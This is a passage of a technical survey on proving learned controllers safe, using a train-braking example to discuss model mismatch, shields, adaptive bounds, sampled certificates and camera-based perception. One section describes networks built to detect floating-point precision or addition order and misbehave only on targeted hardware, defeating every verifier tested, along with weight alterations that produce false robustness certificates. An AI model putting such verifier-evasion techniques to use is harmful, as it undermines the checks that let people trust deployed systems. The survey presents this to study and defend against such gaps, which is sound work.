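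Delay is easy to overlook because the model already contains a time limit, T, but T limits only the time between decisions. In the model, braking starts as soon as the controller decides to brake. If the real brakes take half a second to respond, the train travels another 10 m at full speed. If the train had 105 m left when the controller decided to brake, it would stop 5 m past e.

Timing errors can come from software too. In 1991, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Rounding in its software had made its time calculation wrong by about a third of a second after 100 hours of operation.

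Other people and machines are harder to model than brakes. Fulton and colleagues point out that a model may leave open what others will do, but it must include everything they might do. Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control model doesn't do this for an ordinary road, because it treats the relative acceleration of the two cars as the follower's choice. That is true only if the car in front keeps a constant speed.

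Suppose the follower is 20 m behind, closing at 5 m/s, and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car in front holds its speed, as the model assumes, the follower needs about 2 m of the gap to stop closing. If the car in front also brakes at 6 m/s², the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and the cars collide after four seconds, unless the car in front stops before then.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An assumption about other people contributed to her death. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car had no formal safety proof, but a proof based on a model that left out such pedestrians would not have covered her.

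Simulated tests won't reveal a mismatch between the model and the machine if the simulator is built on the same assumptions as the model. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work, so their quadrotor's perfect safety record in simulation doesn't measure how well their equations describe a physical drone.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

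The network can also differ from its model. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0 because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴.

Rounding can break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). Its output should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

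Rounding also depends on the order in which numbers are added, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations, also lists merging several operations into one as a cause of varying results. A network can therefore give slightly different answers to the same input on the same machine.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) deliberately exploits these differences. The paper builds networks that detect the precision or the order of the additions and change their behaviour in response. Such a network is harmless in theory but can give the wrong answer for most inputs on the targeted hardware. The attack defeated every verifier tested. Verifying with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the theoretical network.

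The danger looks much smaller without an attacker. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a program that certifies image classifiers. A certificate guarantees that no change to an image up to a given size will alter the network's answer. The program was formally proved correct and calculated with exact fractions, but its guarantee covered only networks that run in real arithmetic.

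Murray found false certificates in three ordinarily trained networks, but only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 units. At the limits used in standard tests, 0.141 to 0.3 units, Murray found none for the test images.

Murray then altered the networks' weights. The change to the handwritten-digit network added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors.

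| Altered network | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 204 | 2.5% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, so an accuracy test would hardly reveal the change. The counts of false certificates are minimums because the search may have missed some.

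These networks classify images, but a rough calculation suggests how far ordinary rounding would move the train. If rounding changed the network's chosen acceleration by a millionth of a metre per second squared, the train would be half a micrometre out of place after one second, compared with 20 cm for the weak brakes. An engineer could cover ordinary rounding errors by requiring the network to stay slightly inside the envelope.

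A guarantee that holds even for unusual or malicious weights needs an actual bound on the rounding error. Murray calculates one and makes the certification test stricter to account for it. The new program rejects every certificate that the search refuted and takes milliseconds per image. It loses few valid certificates on all but one of the networks tested.

Another option is to verify the code that the machine runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of them, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

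A shield largely avoids the problem because it tests the action that the deployed network produces, so only the shield's own arithmetic has to be reliable. ModelPlex uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and it accepts an action only if the whole range passes. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a project that also proves this interval arithmetic correct, as part of turning a verified model into verified executable code.

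### Why a more detailed model is not always better

Adding the missing physics to the model can make the proof much harder. If the train's model includes air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed, the braking equation becomes v′ = −B − cv². The formula for speed then contains a tangent, and the formula for position contains a logarithm. Quantifier elimination works on polynomials, so one can no longer insert the solution and let a computer decide the rest.

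The monitor may also become harder to obtain. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their procedure always produces one if the controller and plant contain no inner loops and the equations have suitable solutions. Without such solutions, their proof does not guarantee a monitor. Other methods scale poorly with the number of variables. If a tool divides each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 cells, while the ten variables of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor would give 10²⁰.

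A detailed model also needs more measurements. To predict the braking rate, an engineer might need the train's load, the temperature of the brakes and the condition of the rails. If the model predicts exactly 1.83 m/s² and the train brakes at 1.80, the model is not as accurate as the theorem requires. A cruder model that predicted only a rate of at least 1.6 m/s² would have been correct.

Simple models are therefore often enough, provided they err on the safe side. The train's designer can leave out air resistance by writing v′ ≤ −B for full braking, since the air only slows the train further. Allowing for braking of 1.6 instead of 2 m/s² adds 25 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s, which hardly matters on a 1,000 m approach. Mitsch and Platzer also argue that a controller can evaluate simple models quickly enough for real-time decisions, and that a proof about a simple model is more useful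 than a failed attempt on a complex one.

Modeling the worst case works when that case is known and not much worse than normal conditions. Fulton and Platzer (2019) argue in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* that a single accurate model isn't enough for machines that must work in many different environments. If the rails are sometimes so slippery that a train can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 400 m to stop from 20 m/s. A single model that covers those days makes the train start braking 300 m too early on every dry day.

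## Keeping a guarantee when the model is uncertain

An engineer who doubts the model can still get a guarantee by assuming less, for example only that the brakes meet a certain minimum standard. The guarantee then holds for more machines, but the envelope has to exclude more actions.

### Assuming the worst

If the designer assumes only that the train's brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 1.6 m/s², the proof still works with this lower number. It then covers every train whose brakes are at least that good.

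The table shows the loss of performance for a train that starts 1,000 m before e at 20 m/s and whose brakes actually deliver 2 m/s². The last column gives the fastest trip that stays inside the envelope and stops at e, ignoring the one-second wait between decisions.

| Assumed braking rate | Distance needed to accelerate at 20 m/s | Fastest trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 130.75 m | 40.0 s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 158.3 m | 42.4 s |
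| 1 m/s² | 241 m | 49.3 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 461.5 m | 64.9 s |

A modest allowance for weak brakes adds 2.4 seconds, but an allowance for very slippery rails adds 25 seconds on every dry day. Fulton and Platzer call worst-case analyses sufficient for safety but often overly conservative.

A better fallback can also make an envelope less cautious, as it did for the quadrotor Yun and colleagues tested. Full braking is already the train's best fallback, so only better knowledge of the brakes can shorten its trip.

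### Acting safely for every candidate model

A train can gain that knowledge as it travels. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method starts with several models, each with its own safety proof, and discards the ones that the machine's motion contradicts.

Verification-preserving model updates produce these models. Each update takes a dL formula and a script that proves it, and returns a changed formula with a script that proves the new one. The simplest update replaces a parameter, such as the braking rate B, with a measured value throughout the formula and the script. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, tightens the controller's guards to allow for it, and adapts the proof. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller keeps clear of the whole circle. The most ambitious update needs no initial model and constructs linear differential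 equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data and a safety property.

Updates take a lot of computation, so engineers would normally run them before the machine starts. The learner then repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. Discard each model whose model monitor rejects the last observed change of state.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models accept.
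3. Pick one of these actions, carry it out, and learn from the result.

Suppose the train has three candidate models, with braking rates of 2, 1.6 and 1 m/s². At first the weakest brakes determine the guard, so accelerating from 20 m/s requires 241 m. After one second of full braking from that speed, the models predict speeds of 18, 18.4 and 19 m/s. If the sensors measure 18.4 m/s, only the 1.6 m/s² model remains, and the distance required to accelerate from 20 m/s falls to 158.3 m.

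The safety theorem requires the set of models to contain an accurate one. The learner never discards the accurate model because that model's monitor never rejects the behavior that actually occurs. Every action must therefore pass the accurate model's controller monitor, so the model's safety proof covers the whole run. Wrong models only add restrictions on the train's actions until the learner discards them. Under Justified Speculative Control, by contrast, a failed check lifts every restriction.

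Accelerating doesn't distinguish the three models, because they all predict the same result. An active version of the method therefore sometimes forces an action that will rule out a wrong model, provided that the action is permitted under all the remaining models. If such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, the probability that any wrong model remains tends to zero. For the train, full braking is such an action whenever the train is moving.

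Early experiments aren't always worthwhile, though. Suppose the true braking rate is 1.6 m/s². On the 1,000 m trip, the train can accelerate until about 600 m before e, where accelerating further would be unsafe under the weakest model. It then has to brake anyway, and one second of braking reveals the true rate. The trip takes about 42.7 seconds, only 0.3 seconds longer than if the controller had known the rate from the start. Testing the brakes immediately would increase the total to 43.7 seconds. Experiments are more useful when the machine would never take the informative action just by pursuing its reward.

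Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, and its value changed between episodes. In 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and Justified Speculative Control had 204. The new method also earned substantially more reward. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because Justified Speculative Control had a single model that was usually wrong, while the new method could find the right factor.

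In another test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The learner restored the full set of models at the start of each subtask, because a model it had ruled out at the intersection could be correct at the crosswalk.

The main weakness is that the set of candidate models has to include the true one. Real brakes are more likely to deliver 1.63 m/s² than exactly 1.6, so each candidate would have to cover a range. If every candidate is wrong, the learner may discard them all. The published algorithm then allows every action, because no monitor is left to reject any.

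The learner also never restores a discarded model during a task. If the brakes deliver 2 m/s² when cold and 1.6 m/s² when hot, a test with cold brakes eliminates the model that will be accurate once they heat up. The set would have to include a model that covers both conditions.

The proofs also don't strictly cover the code that ran in the experiments, because Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand and ran them in a simulation with discrete time steps. They point to a verified compiler that could solve this problem.

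### Envelopes that widen during the journey

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* replaces the list of models with a single proof that holds for all values of the unknown quantities. The controller works with bounds on these quantities, and the envelope widens as measurements tighten the bounds.

One of the paper's examples is a train whose real acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u. Neither θ nor φ is known. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that θ is 1, so only φ is unknown, as on a track with a steady but unknown slope. If φ is at most φ̄, full braking slows the train by at least B − φ̄ and full power accelerates it by at most A + φ̄. The guard for accelerating becomes

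e − p > vT + (A + φ̄)T²/2 + (v + (A + φ̄)T)²/(2(B − φ̄))

An engineer proves this guard safe once, for every φ̄ below B. During the journey, the shield inserts the best bound it has.

The bound comes from noisy measurements of φ. If the measurement errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, adding zσ to a measurement gives an upper bound that falls below φ with probability at most ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the amount added to zσ/√n. The next table assumes that σ is 0.1 m/s², that the true φ and the average of the measurements are both 0, and that the designer initially guarantees only φ ≤ 0.8.

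| Measurements averaged | φ̄ | Guaranteed braking | Distance needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 m/s² | 1.20 m/s² | 219 m |
| 1 | 0.56 m/s² | 1.44 m/s² | 182 m |
| 25 | 0.11 m/s² | 1.89 m/s² | 139 m |
| 100 | 0.06 m/s² | 1.94 m/s² | 135 m |

After 100 measurements, uncertainty costs the train only about 4 m.

Each update subtracts its ε from a safety budget, the total probability of failure the designer accepts. The main theorem shows that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the train remains just as safe.

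A separate inference policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to average. The agent can learn this policy too, but the policy must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could take 100 measurements and keep only the most favourable one, which could make a false bound up to 100 times as likely. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later cycle, because the agent's state may by then depend on that measurement.

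The bounds tighten between control cycles, and each update must preserve the invariant, as each control cycle does. The invariant requires the train to be more than v²/(2(B − φ̄)) metres before e. Lowering φ̄ shortens the required distance, so a train that satisfied the invariant before the update still satisfies it afterwards.

Suppose a badly designed invariant instead required 118 m before an update and 125 m after it. A train with 120 m left would satisfy the invariant before the update but not after, and the proof would no longer cover it. The designer therefore has to prove that tighter bounds can only make the invariant easier to satisfy. Finding that the slope φ is larger than φ̄ doesn't count as tightening, because it means the old bound was false. The safety budget covers the probability of that.

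Guaranteeing safety on a slope that varies along the track requires further assumptions. In the paper's hill example, the extra acceleration from the slope never exceeds 3 m/s² and changes by at most 0.0025 m/s² per metre. The brakes deliver 4 m/s² on level track. If the shield uses only the overall limit, the guaranteed braking is 1 m/s², and stopping from 30 m/s takes up to 450 m.

Now suppose measurements show that the extra acceleration at the train's position is at most 0.1 m/s². Within 450 m it can rise by at most 1.125 m/s², to 1.225 m/s². The train can then brake at 2.775 m/s² or more, so it stops within 162 m. As the train moves on, the shield raises the local bound by 0.0025 m/s² per metre until it gets a better measurement.

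The paper tests adaptive shields on four tasks, including the hill train and the aircraft described earlier, where an adaptive shield earned more reward than a fixed one. The table gives the results for the other two tasks, with two versions of the first. The fixed shields use only the initial bounds. All figures are averages over three training runs, and no shielded agent crashed in any of them.

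| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on varied tracks, slope changes quickly, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, slope changes slowly, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |

The river task shows how much a fixed shield can reduce performance. The robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can detect it only from within 5 m with its lamp on. Under the fixed shield, the robot can never be certain enough to cross, so it receives a penalty of 0.1 in each of 50 steps. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, turn on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

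In the aircraft task, the shield can allow gentler manoeuvres if it establishes that the intruder follows the collision-avoidance rules. Each observation has a 10⁻⁴ chance of wrongly indicating that the intruder does. The allowed risk is 10⁻⁷ per flight, so one observation isn't enough, but two independent ones reduce the risk to 10⁻⁸.

The budget also affects performance. The aircraft's return was 10.1 with a budget of 10⁻¹ per flight and 6.0 with a budget of 10⁻⁹. On the varied tracks with a noisy sensor, there were an average of 124 crashes in training with a budget of 10⁻¹, and none with budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less.

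The return also depends on which inequality the shield uses to bound the average measurement error. The hill train's errors were uniform, not Gaussian, so the shield needed a general inequality. The return was 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality and 5.4 with Chebyshev's, which gives looser bounds here and did no better than the fixed shield's 5.5.

The learned inference policies did reasonably well. When the slope changed quickly, the learned policy had a return of 9.1, compared with 9.6 for updating the bounds at every step. With the noisy sensor, it again reached 9.1, compared with 6.4 for updating at every step and 8.7 for updating every 20 steps.

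The designer of an adaptive shield must still know which quantities are unknown, how quickly they can change, and how the measurement errors behave. A railway could survey its track to check the limit on slope changes. The effect of wet leaves is harder to bound, because the braking rate may drop sharply within a few metres, and a measurement taken before that point doesn't predict the drop.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

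An adaptive shield can fail because of unlucky sensor noise. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) offers a guarantee whose probability is taken over the scenarios the machine may meet. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and the method draws scenarios at random from a simulator.

The method trains a neural network and then tests it on new scenarios. If the network breaks a safety rule or earns less than a promised reward, the method adds the failed scenarios to the training set and continues training. A network that passes gets a certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, it fails in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues set both numbers to 1%.

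The certificate requires no equations of motion and no assumption that the dynamics are smooth. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, 459 runs without a failure would be enough for one fixed policy, but the experiments required well over 1,000. The extra runs make sense when a method retrains and retests its policies, because each new attempt gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

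The method works on machines far too complex for the proofs in earlier sections. It certified a simulated humanoid robot that must run without falling. When Curcio and colleagues ran the same safety test on 25 publicly available policies for four simulated robots, 19 failed. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, while ordinary learning methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

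Preparing for uncertainty lowered the certified reward here too. Adding 1% noise to the simulated sensors and motors reduced it by 10% for the humanoid and by 27% for a two-legged walker.

The certificate allows failures in up to 1% of scenarios, although the paper describes the humanoid as never falling, whatever its starting state. For a train, that limit could mean one overshoot in every 100 trips. Lowering it to one in a million would again take millions of runs without a failure.

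The percentages also apply only to the simulator and the rate at which it produces slippery rails. Curcio and colleagues leave tests on real machines to future work.

### Learning the dynamics with error bars

Another approach is to estimate the equations of motion from real data and track how wrong the estimate might be. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process predicts the next state from the current state and action, with an error band that is narrow near recorded data and wide elsewhere.

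Before training, the algorithm draws many possible versions of the dynamics at random. It accepts a policy only if it is safe under all of them by a small margin. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the margin covers the remaining difference. As data comes in, the algorithm clips each version to fit inside the new error bands. This makes the versions more alike, so more policies are safe under all of them.

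The safety theorem makes three assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and Gaussian.
- The initial model's error belongs to a particular class of functions, with a known limit on its norm, which measures roughly how large and how irregular the error is.
- At least one policy is safe, with room to spare, for all dynamics that this limit allows.

Under these assumptions, every policy the algorithm uses meets the safety limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that none of the random versions is close to the truth, and the other covers the chance that the error bands miss it.

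The safety limit applies to an average, because Vignola and colleagues bound the expected cost of an episode rather than the cost of each run. If an overshoot has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the theorem allows a policy that overshoots once in 100 trips. They leave guarantees for every state to future work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) rejects guarantees on averages as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. Its method also learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, but it uses their error estimates to check each action without sampling, and switches to a safe backup policy when necessary.

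The number of random versions that the theorem requires can be enormous. For n state variables and a norm limit of b, it is at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(b²/2 + s)))

where s grows as the required closeness to the truth increases. Take b = 2 and δ = 1%. Even if s were zero, four state variables would require about 13,700 versions, and ten would require more than 2 billion. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

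In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the safety limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. The algorithm also improved the driving of a real remote-controlled car while keeping it safe around an obstacle. The car's dynamics model was a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem doesn't apply to that test.

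The value of the guarantee depends mostly on the norm limit. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* objects that assumptions of this kind are nearly impossible to check by experiment. The objection is strong for the train, because a short patch of wet leaves makes the braking rate an irregular function of position, and data from clean track can't show how irregular it gets.

### Is a guarantee possible without prior knowledge?

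Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose a train has braked successfully 1,000 times, always from 20 m/s or less. This record is consistent both with brakes that work at every speed and with brakes that fail above 20 m/s, so a guarantee at 21 m/s requires an assumption, for example that braking changes only gradually with speed. Before its first trip, the train has no data, and every action is dangerous under some conceivable dynamics.

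*SMC-ES* relies on sampled runs and assumes nothing about the form of the dynamics, but it does assume that future situations will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It also needs a simulator in which failures do no harm, because on a real railway the 459 test runs would have no safety guarantee.

Fulton and Platzer's update that builds a model from data alone also relies on prior knowledge, because it assumes that linear equations describe the machine. A safety guarantee therefore does require prior knowledge, but this can be a limit on the braking rate, a short list of models or a safe starting policy instead of a set of equations. Even guaranteeing that a parked train is safe requires knowing that its brakes can hold it on the slope.

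## When the policy sees images and the proof speaks of positions

Every guard so far has used the distance to e as a number, but a train that drives by camera receives pixels. An end-to-end policy, which maps raw sensor data directly to actions, can learn to drive without calculating that distance, but a shield can't check e − p until something has extracted it from the image. The guarantee therefore depends on that perception step as well as on the brakes.

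If the camera's distance reading is wrong by at most ε metres, the shield can subtract ε from it. With ε = 5 m, the train at 20 m/s may accelerate only if the reading exceeds 135.75 m, because the true distance is then certain to exceed the 130.75 m that the proof requires. But the train may have to brake with 140 m left if the reading is 5 m too short.

Errors in speed can require a larger margin. If the train had no speedometer and estimated its speed from two distance readings taken a second apart, each off by up to 5 m, the estimate could be wrong by 10 m/s. The guard would then have to allow for a speed of 30 m/s, which requires 270.75 m before adding the allowance for error in the distance reading.

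### Locating only what matters for safety

Fulton and colleagues tested their FOSSIL system on the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player must collect bird seed and avoid a coyote and a car. FOSSIL finds the safety-relevant objects by comparing the screen with small template pictures of them, and a monitor checks each action against the objects' positions. The policy network still receives the whole screen, so it can learn to collect the seed even though FOSSIL never locates it.

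In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) replaced the templates with a trained object detector and proved a safety theorem. Their system, VSRL, needs one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background. It pastes the objects onto the background at different positions and angles to make training images in which the objects' positions are known. From these, a neural network learns to estimate, for each pixel, the probability that an object of a given type is centred there.

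During learning, a controller monitor derived from a dL proof checks each proposed action against the detected positions. If the monitor rejects the action, VSRL picks one at random from those the monitor accepts. Hunt and colleagues expect this to discourage the learner from choosing forbidden actions, because the result is less predictable than it would be with a fixed replacement.

They compared VSRL with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on four tasks. VSRL used PPO too, so the two differed only in the guard.

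| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Violations in training, PPO | Violations in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Follow another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last task, the agent can earn more reward by hitting obstacles, because each collision removes the obstacle and creates new messes to clean up. VSRL never hit an obstacle, but *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* reports that both learners struggled with the last two tasks. Plain PPO gained nothing from its violations, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guard works on a learner that has become good at earning reward this way.

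Detection was also easy because the tasks use simple two-dimensional graphics in which objects never change size, and the detector was trained on pasted copies of those objects. A real stop marker looks larger as the train approaches, and it looks different in rain.

### What the theorem assumes about the detector

Like the theorem for Justified Speculative Control, VSRL's safety theorem assumes an accurate model of the machine and at least one safe action in every state. It also assumes that the detected position of every object is within ε of the true one. VSRL also comes with a proof that if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy without the guard, it converges to the best safe policy with it.

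In 2020, Hunt and colleagues called their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems, but in the version published in 2021 they called the assumption about detection strong. They said that no method exists for verifying that a detector's errors stay within ε, and that there is no compelling evidence that such errors cover all the ways detectors fail. They kept the assumption because safety can't be guaranteed without some limit on how the vision system fails.

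The second admission is more serious, because a larger ε doesn't help if the detector misses the marker altogether. The detector might also pick out a marker on the neighbouring track, 300 m further on. The shield would then let the train accelerate past e, even though every calculation after the detection was correct.

Even small detection errors can violate the theorem's requirement that the model allow the change from each detected position to the next. If one reading is 3 m too long and the next is 3 m too short, the train seems to have moved 6 m more than it did. A model with exact equations of motion does not allow such a jump, so the designer has to include the jitter in the model or prove the invariant for the true positions, as in the 135.75 m calculation.

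### Why "the vision system is correct" is hard to write down

The property that an engineer would like to prove about a distance-reading network N looks short:

for every image x that the camera can take at distance d, |N(x) − d| ≤ ε

Connecting positions to images is difficult because no formula lists every image a camera can take 130 m before the marker. Low sun, snow, a dirty lens or a branch in front of the marker can all change the image. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that no established methods exist for modelling the range of real-world images a system might encounter.

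Most verification of vision networks has instead concerned robustness to small pixel changes. For a given image x, the property is

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ η

A verifier can check this property because it concerns only the network and one known image. But the property doesn't involve the true distance d, so a network that outputs 500 m for every image is perfectly robust, and it would let the train accelerate past e. Fog can also change every pixel by far more than δ, so robustness doesn't guarantee a correct reading in fog, even if the network reads the clear image correctly. The property is useful against small, deliberate changes to the image.

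Fulton and colleagues suggest starting from the control task and writing partial specifications, many of them about sequences of images. For example, objects shouldn't vanish between frames and should move in physically plausible ways. During an approach at a steady 20 m/s, the distance reading should fall by about 20 m each second. This check would expose a detector that jumps between two markers, but not one that consistently follows the wrong marker. Proving such properties also requires new tools. Existing tools for physical systems handle time but typically only 10 to 15 equations, while tools for vision networks handle thousands of pixels but not time.

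### Verifying the controller for every error within a bound

Verification can avoid the specification problem by leaving the images out. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2025) treat the perception system as a source of errors of limited size and ask whether the controller is safe under all such errors.

The method gives each state a value, which is the smallest clearance from danger that the machine would have over a fixed period if the errors were always as harmful as possible. At the end of the period, the value is the current clearance. The method then works backwards in time over a grid of states, choosing at each point the error that lowers the value most. If the value at the starting state is positive, the machine stays safe for the whole period.

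Lin and colleagues applied it to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images from a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then set bounds that contained a chosen share of them. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe in the worst case, but the analysis found other settings that were safe.

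In a second study, a simulated rover drives among obstacles in the lunar night. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and turning them on resets the error to zero. The analysis determined how long the rover could safely drive in the dark. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid state, with random errors, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

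The unproved assumption is now the error bound. Lin and colleagues point out that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error in service, though the result is then more conservative. But nobody knows in advance how large that bound must be, and covering a missed marker may require one so large that no controller passes verification. A bound with 99.68% coverage is exceeded on about one test image in 310. If the aircraft took one image a second and such errors were as common in service as in testing, an error would exceed the bound about every five minutes. One such error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, because the analysis assumes harmful errors at every moment, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

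### Replacing the camera with a network

An error bound treats the network's mistakes as arbitrary, although they depend on what is in the image. To include the images in the proof, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the camera (*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, 2021). This network takes the machine's state and a few extra numbers and outputs an image. Joined to the controller, it forms a larger network whose inputs are a handful of numbers instead of pixels, so existing verifiers can analyze it.

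The guarantee covers the images the surrogate can generate. To check how well these represent the camera's images, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the surrogate could generate.

The extra numbers stand for everything that varies between two images taken in the same state. In the original design, they are random noise with no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow for a wide range of them. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed these numbers, so the surrogate produces one image per state. They also trained the surrogate to produce images that lead the controller to choose the same action as the real image would. On four simulated tasks, the computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a noise-based surrogate.

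Images caused most of the remaining overestimate, 67% to 78% on average. In a braking task with four uncertain quantities, the method left 55.55% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds of computing, even though each braking run lasted only 2 seconds.

With this surrogate, the proof assumes that the controller takes the same action on the real image as on the generated one. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption but did not prove it, and they expect difficulty with large changes in lighting, because the surrogate generates only one image per state. Training the surrogate to match the controller's actions can also make it a worse model of the camera. When they gave that aim too much weight, the images became much less accurate, though the actions still matched.

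*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), from the team behind CLIPPER, takes the opposite approach and restores the variation in a form that engineers can interpret. The extra numbers in its surrogate are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier lets them change at every step, which is 20 times a second in the braking test. Real weather doesn't change that fast, so the proof covers more cases than it needs to.

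In that test, the policy must stop a car before an obstacle, given the car's true speed and a camera image of 32 × 32 pixels. The verifier divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and marks a cell unsafe if it finds even one failing run that starts there. The first row of the table gives the earlier result by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025).

| Images | Surrogate | Verifier | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
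|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | noise-based | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | noise-based | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | physical quantities | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor and the colour result took 550. The verifier had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 hours. These are the first verification results for the colour version. For the noise-based colour surrogate, which has 130 times as many parameters, the problem didn't fit in the processor's memory.

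They also had to replace part of the car's vision system. The original network uses attention, which verifiers handle poorly, so they substituted a simpler design. In a trial limited to 10 hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network was less accurate, with an average error in distance of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

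Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the surrogate on images from a driving simulator, so the proof applies to a real road only if the surrogate matches the simulator and the simulator matches the road.

Geng and colleagues suggest, as future work, closing such gaps statistically by bounding how far the real machine drifts from the simulated one. The bound would have to be strict. As with test runs, 459 independent images without an excessive error would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than 1% of images have one. At 20 images a second, that still permits an average of one excessive error every five seconds. Reducing the limit to one an hour would take about 330,000 independent images without an excessive error, and consecutive frames from the same drive are too similar to count as independent.

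## Why proofs take so much work and how far automation helps

A proof that a controller is safe covers one model, and changing the model can mean redoing part of the proof. Proving results about learning algorithms, such as the theorem that Q-learning converges, is a separate and also difficult task, but one proof covers every machine that uses the algorithm.

### From the train's formula to plain arithmetic

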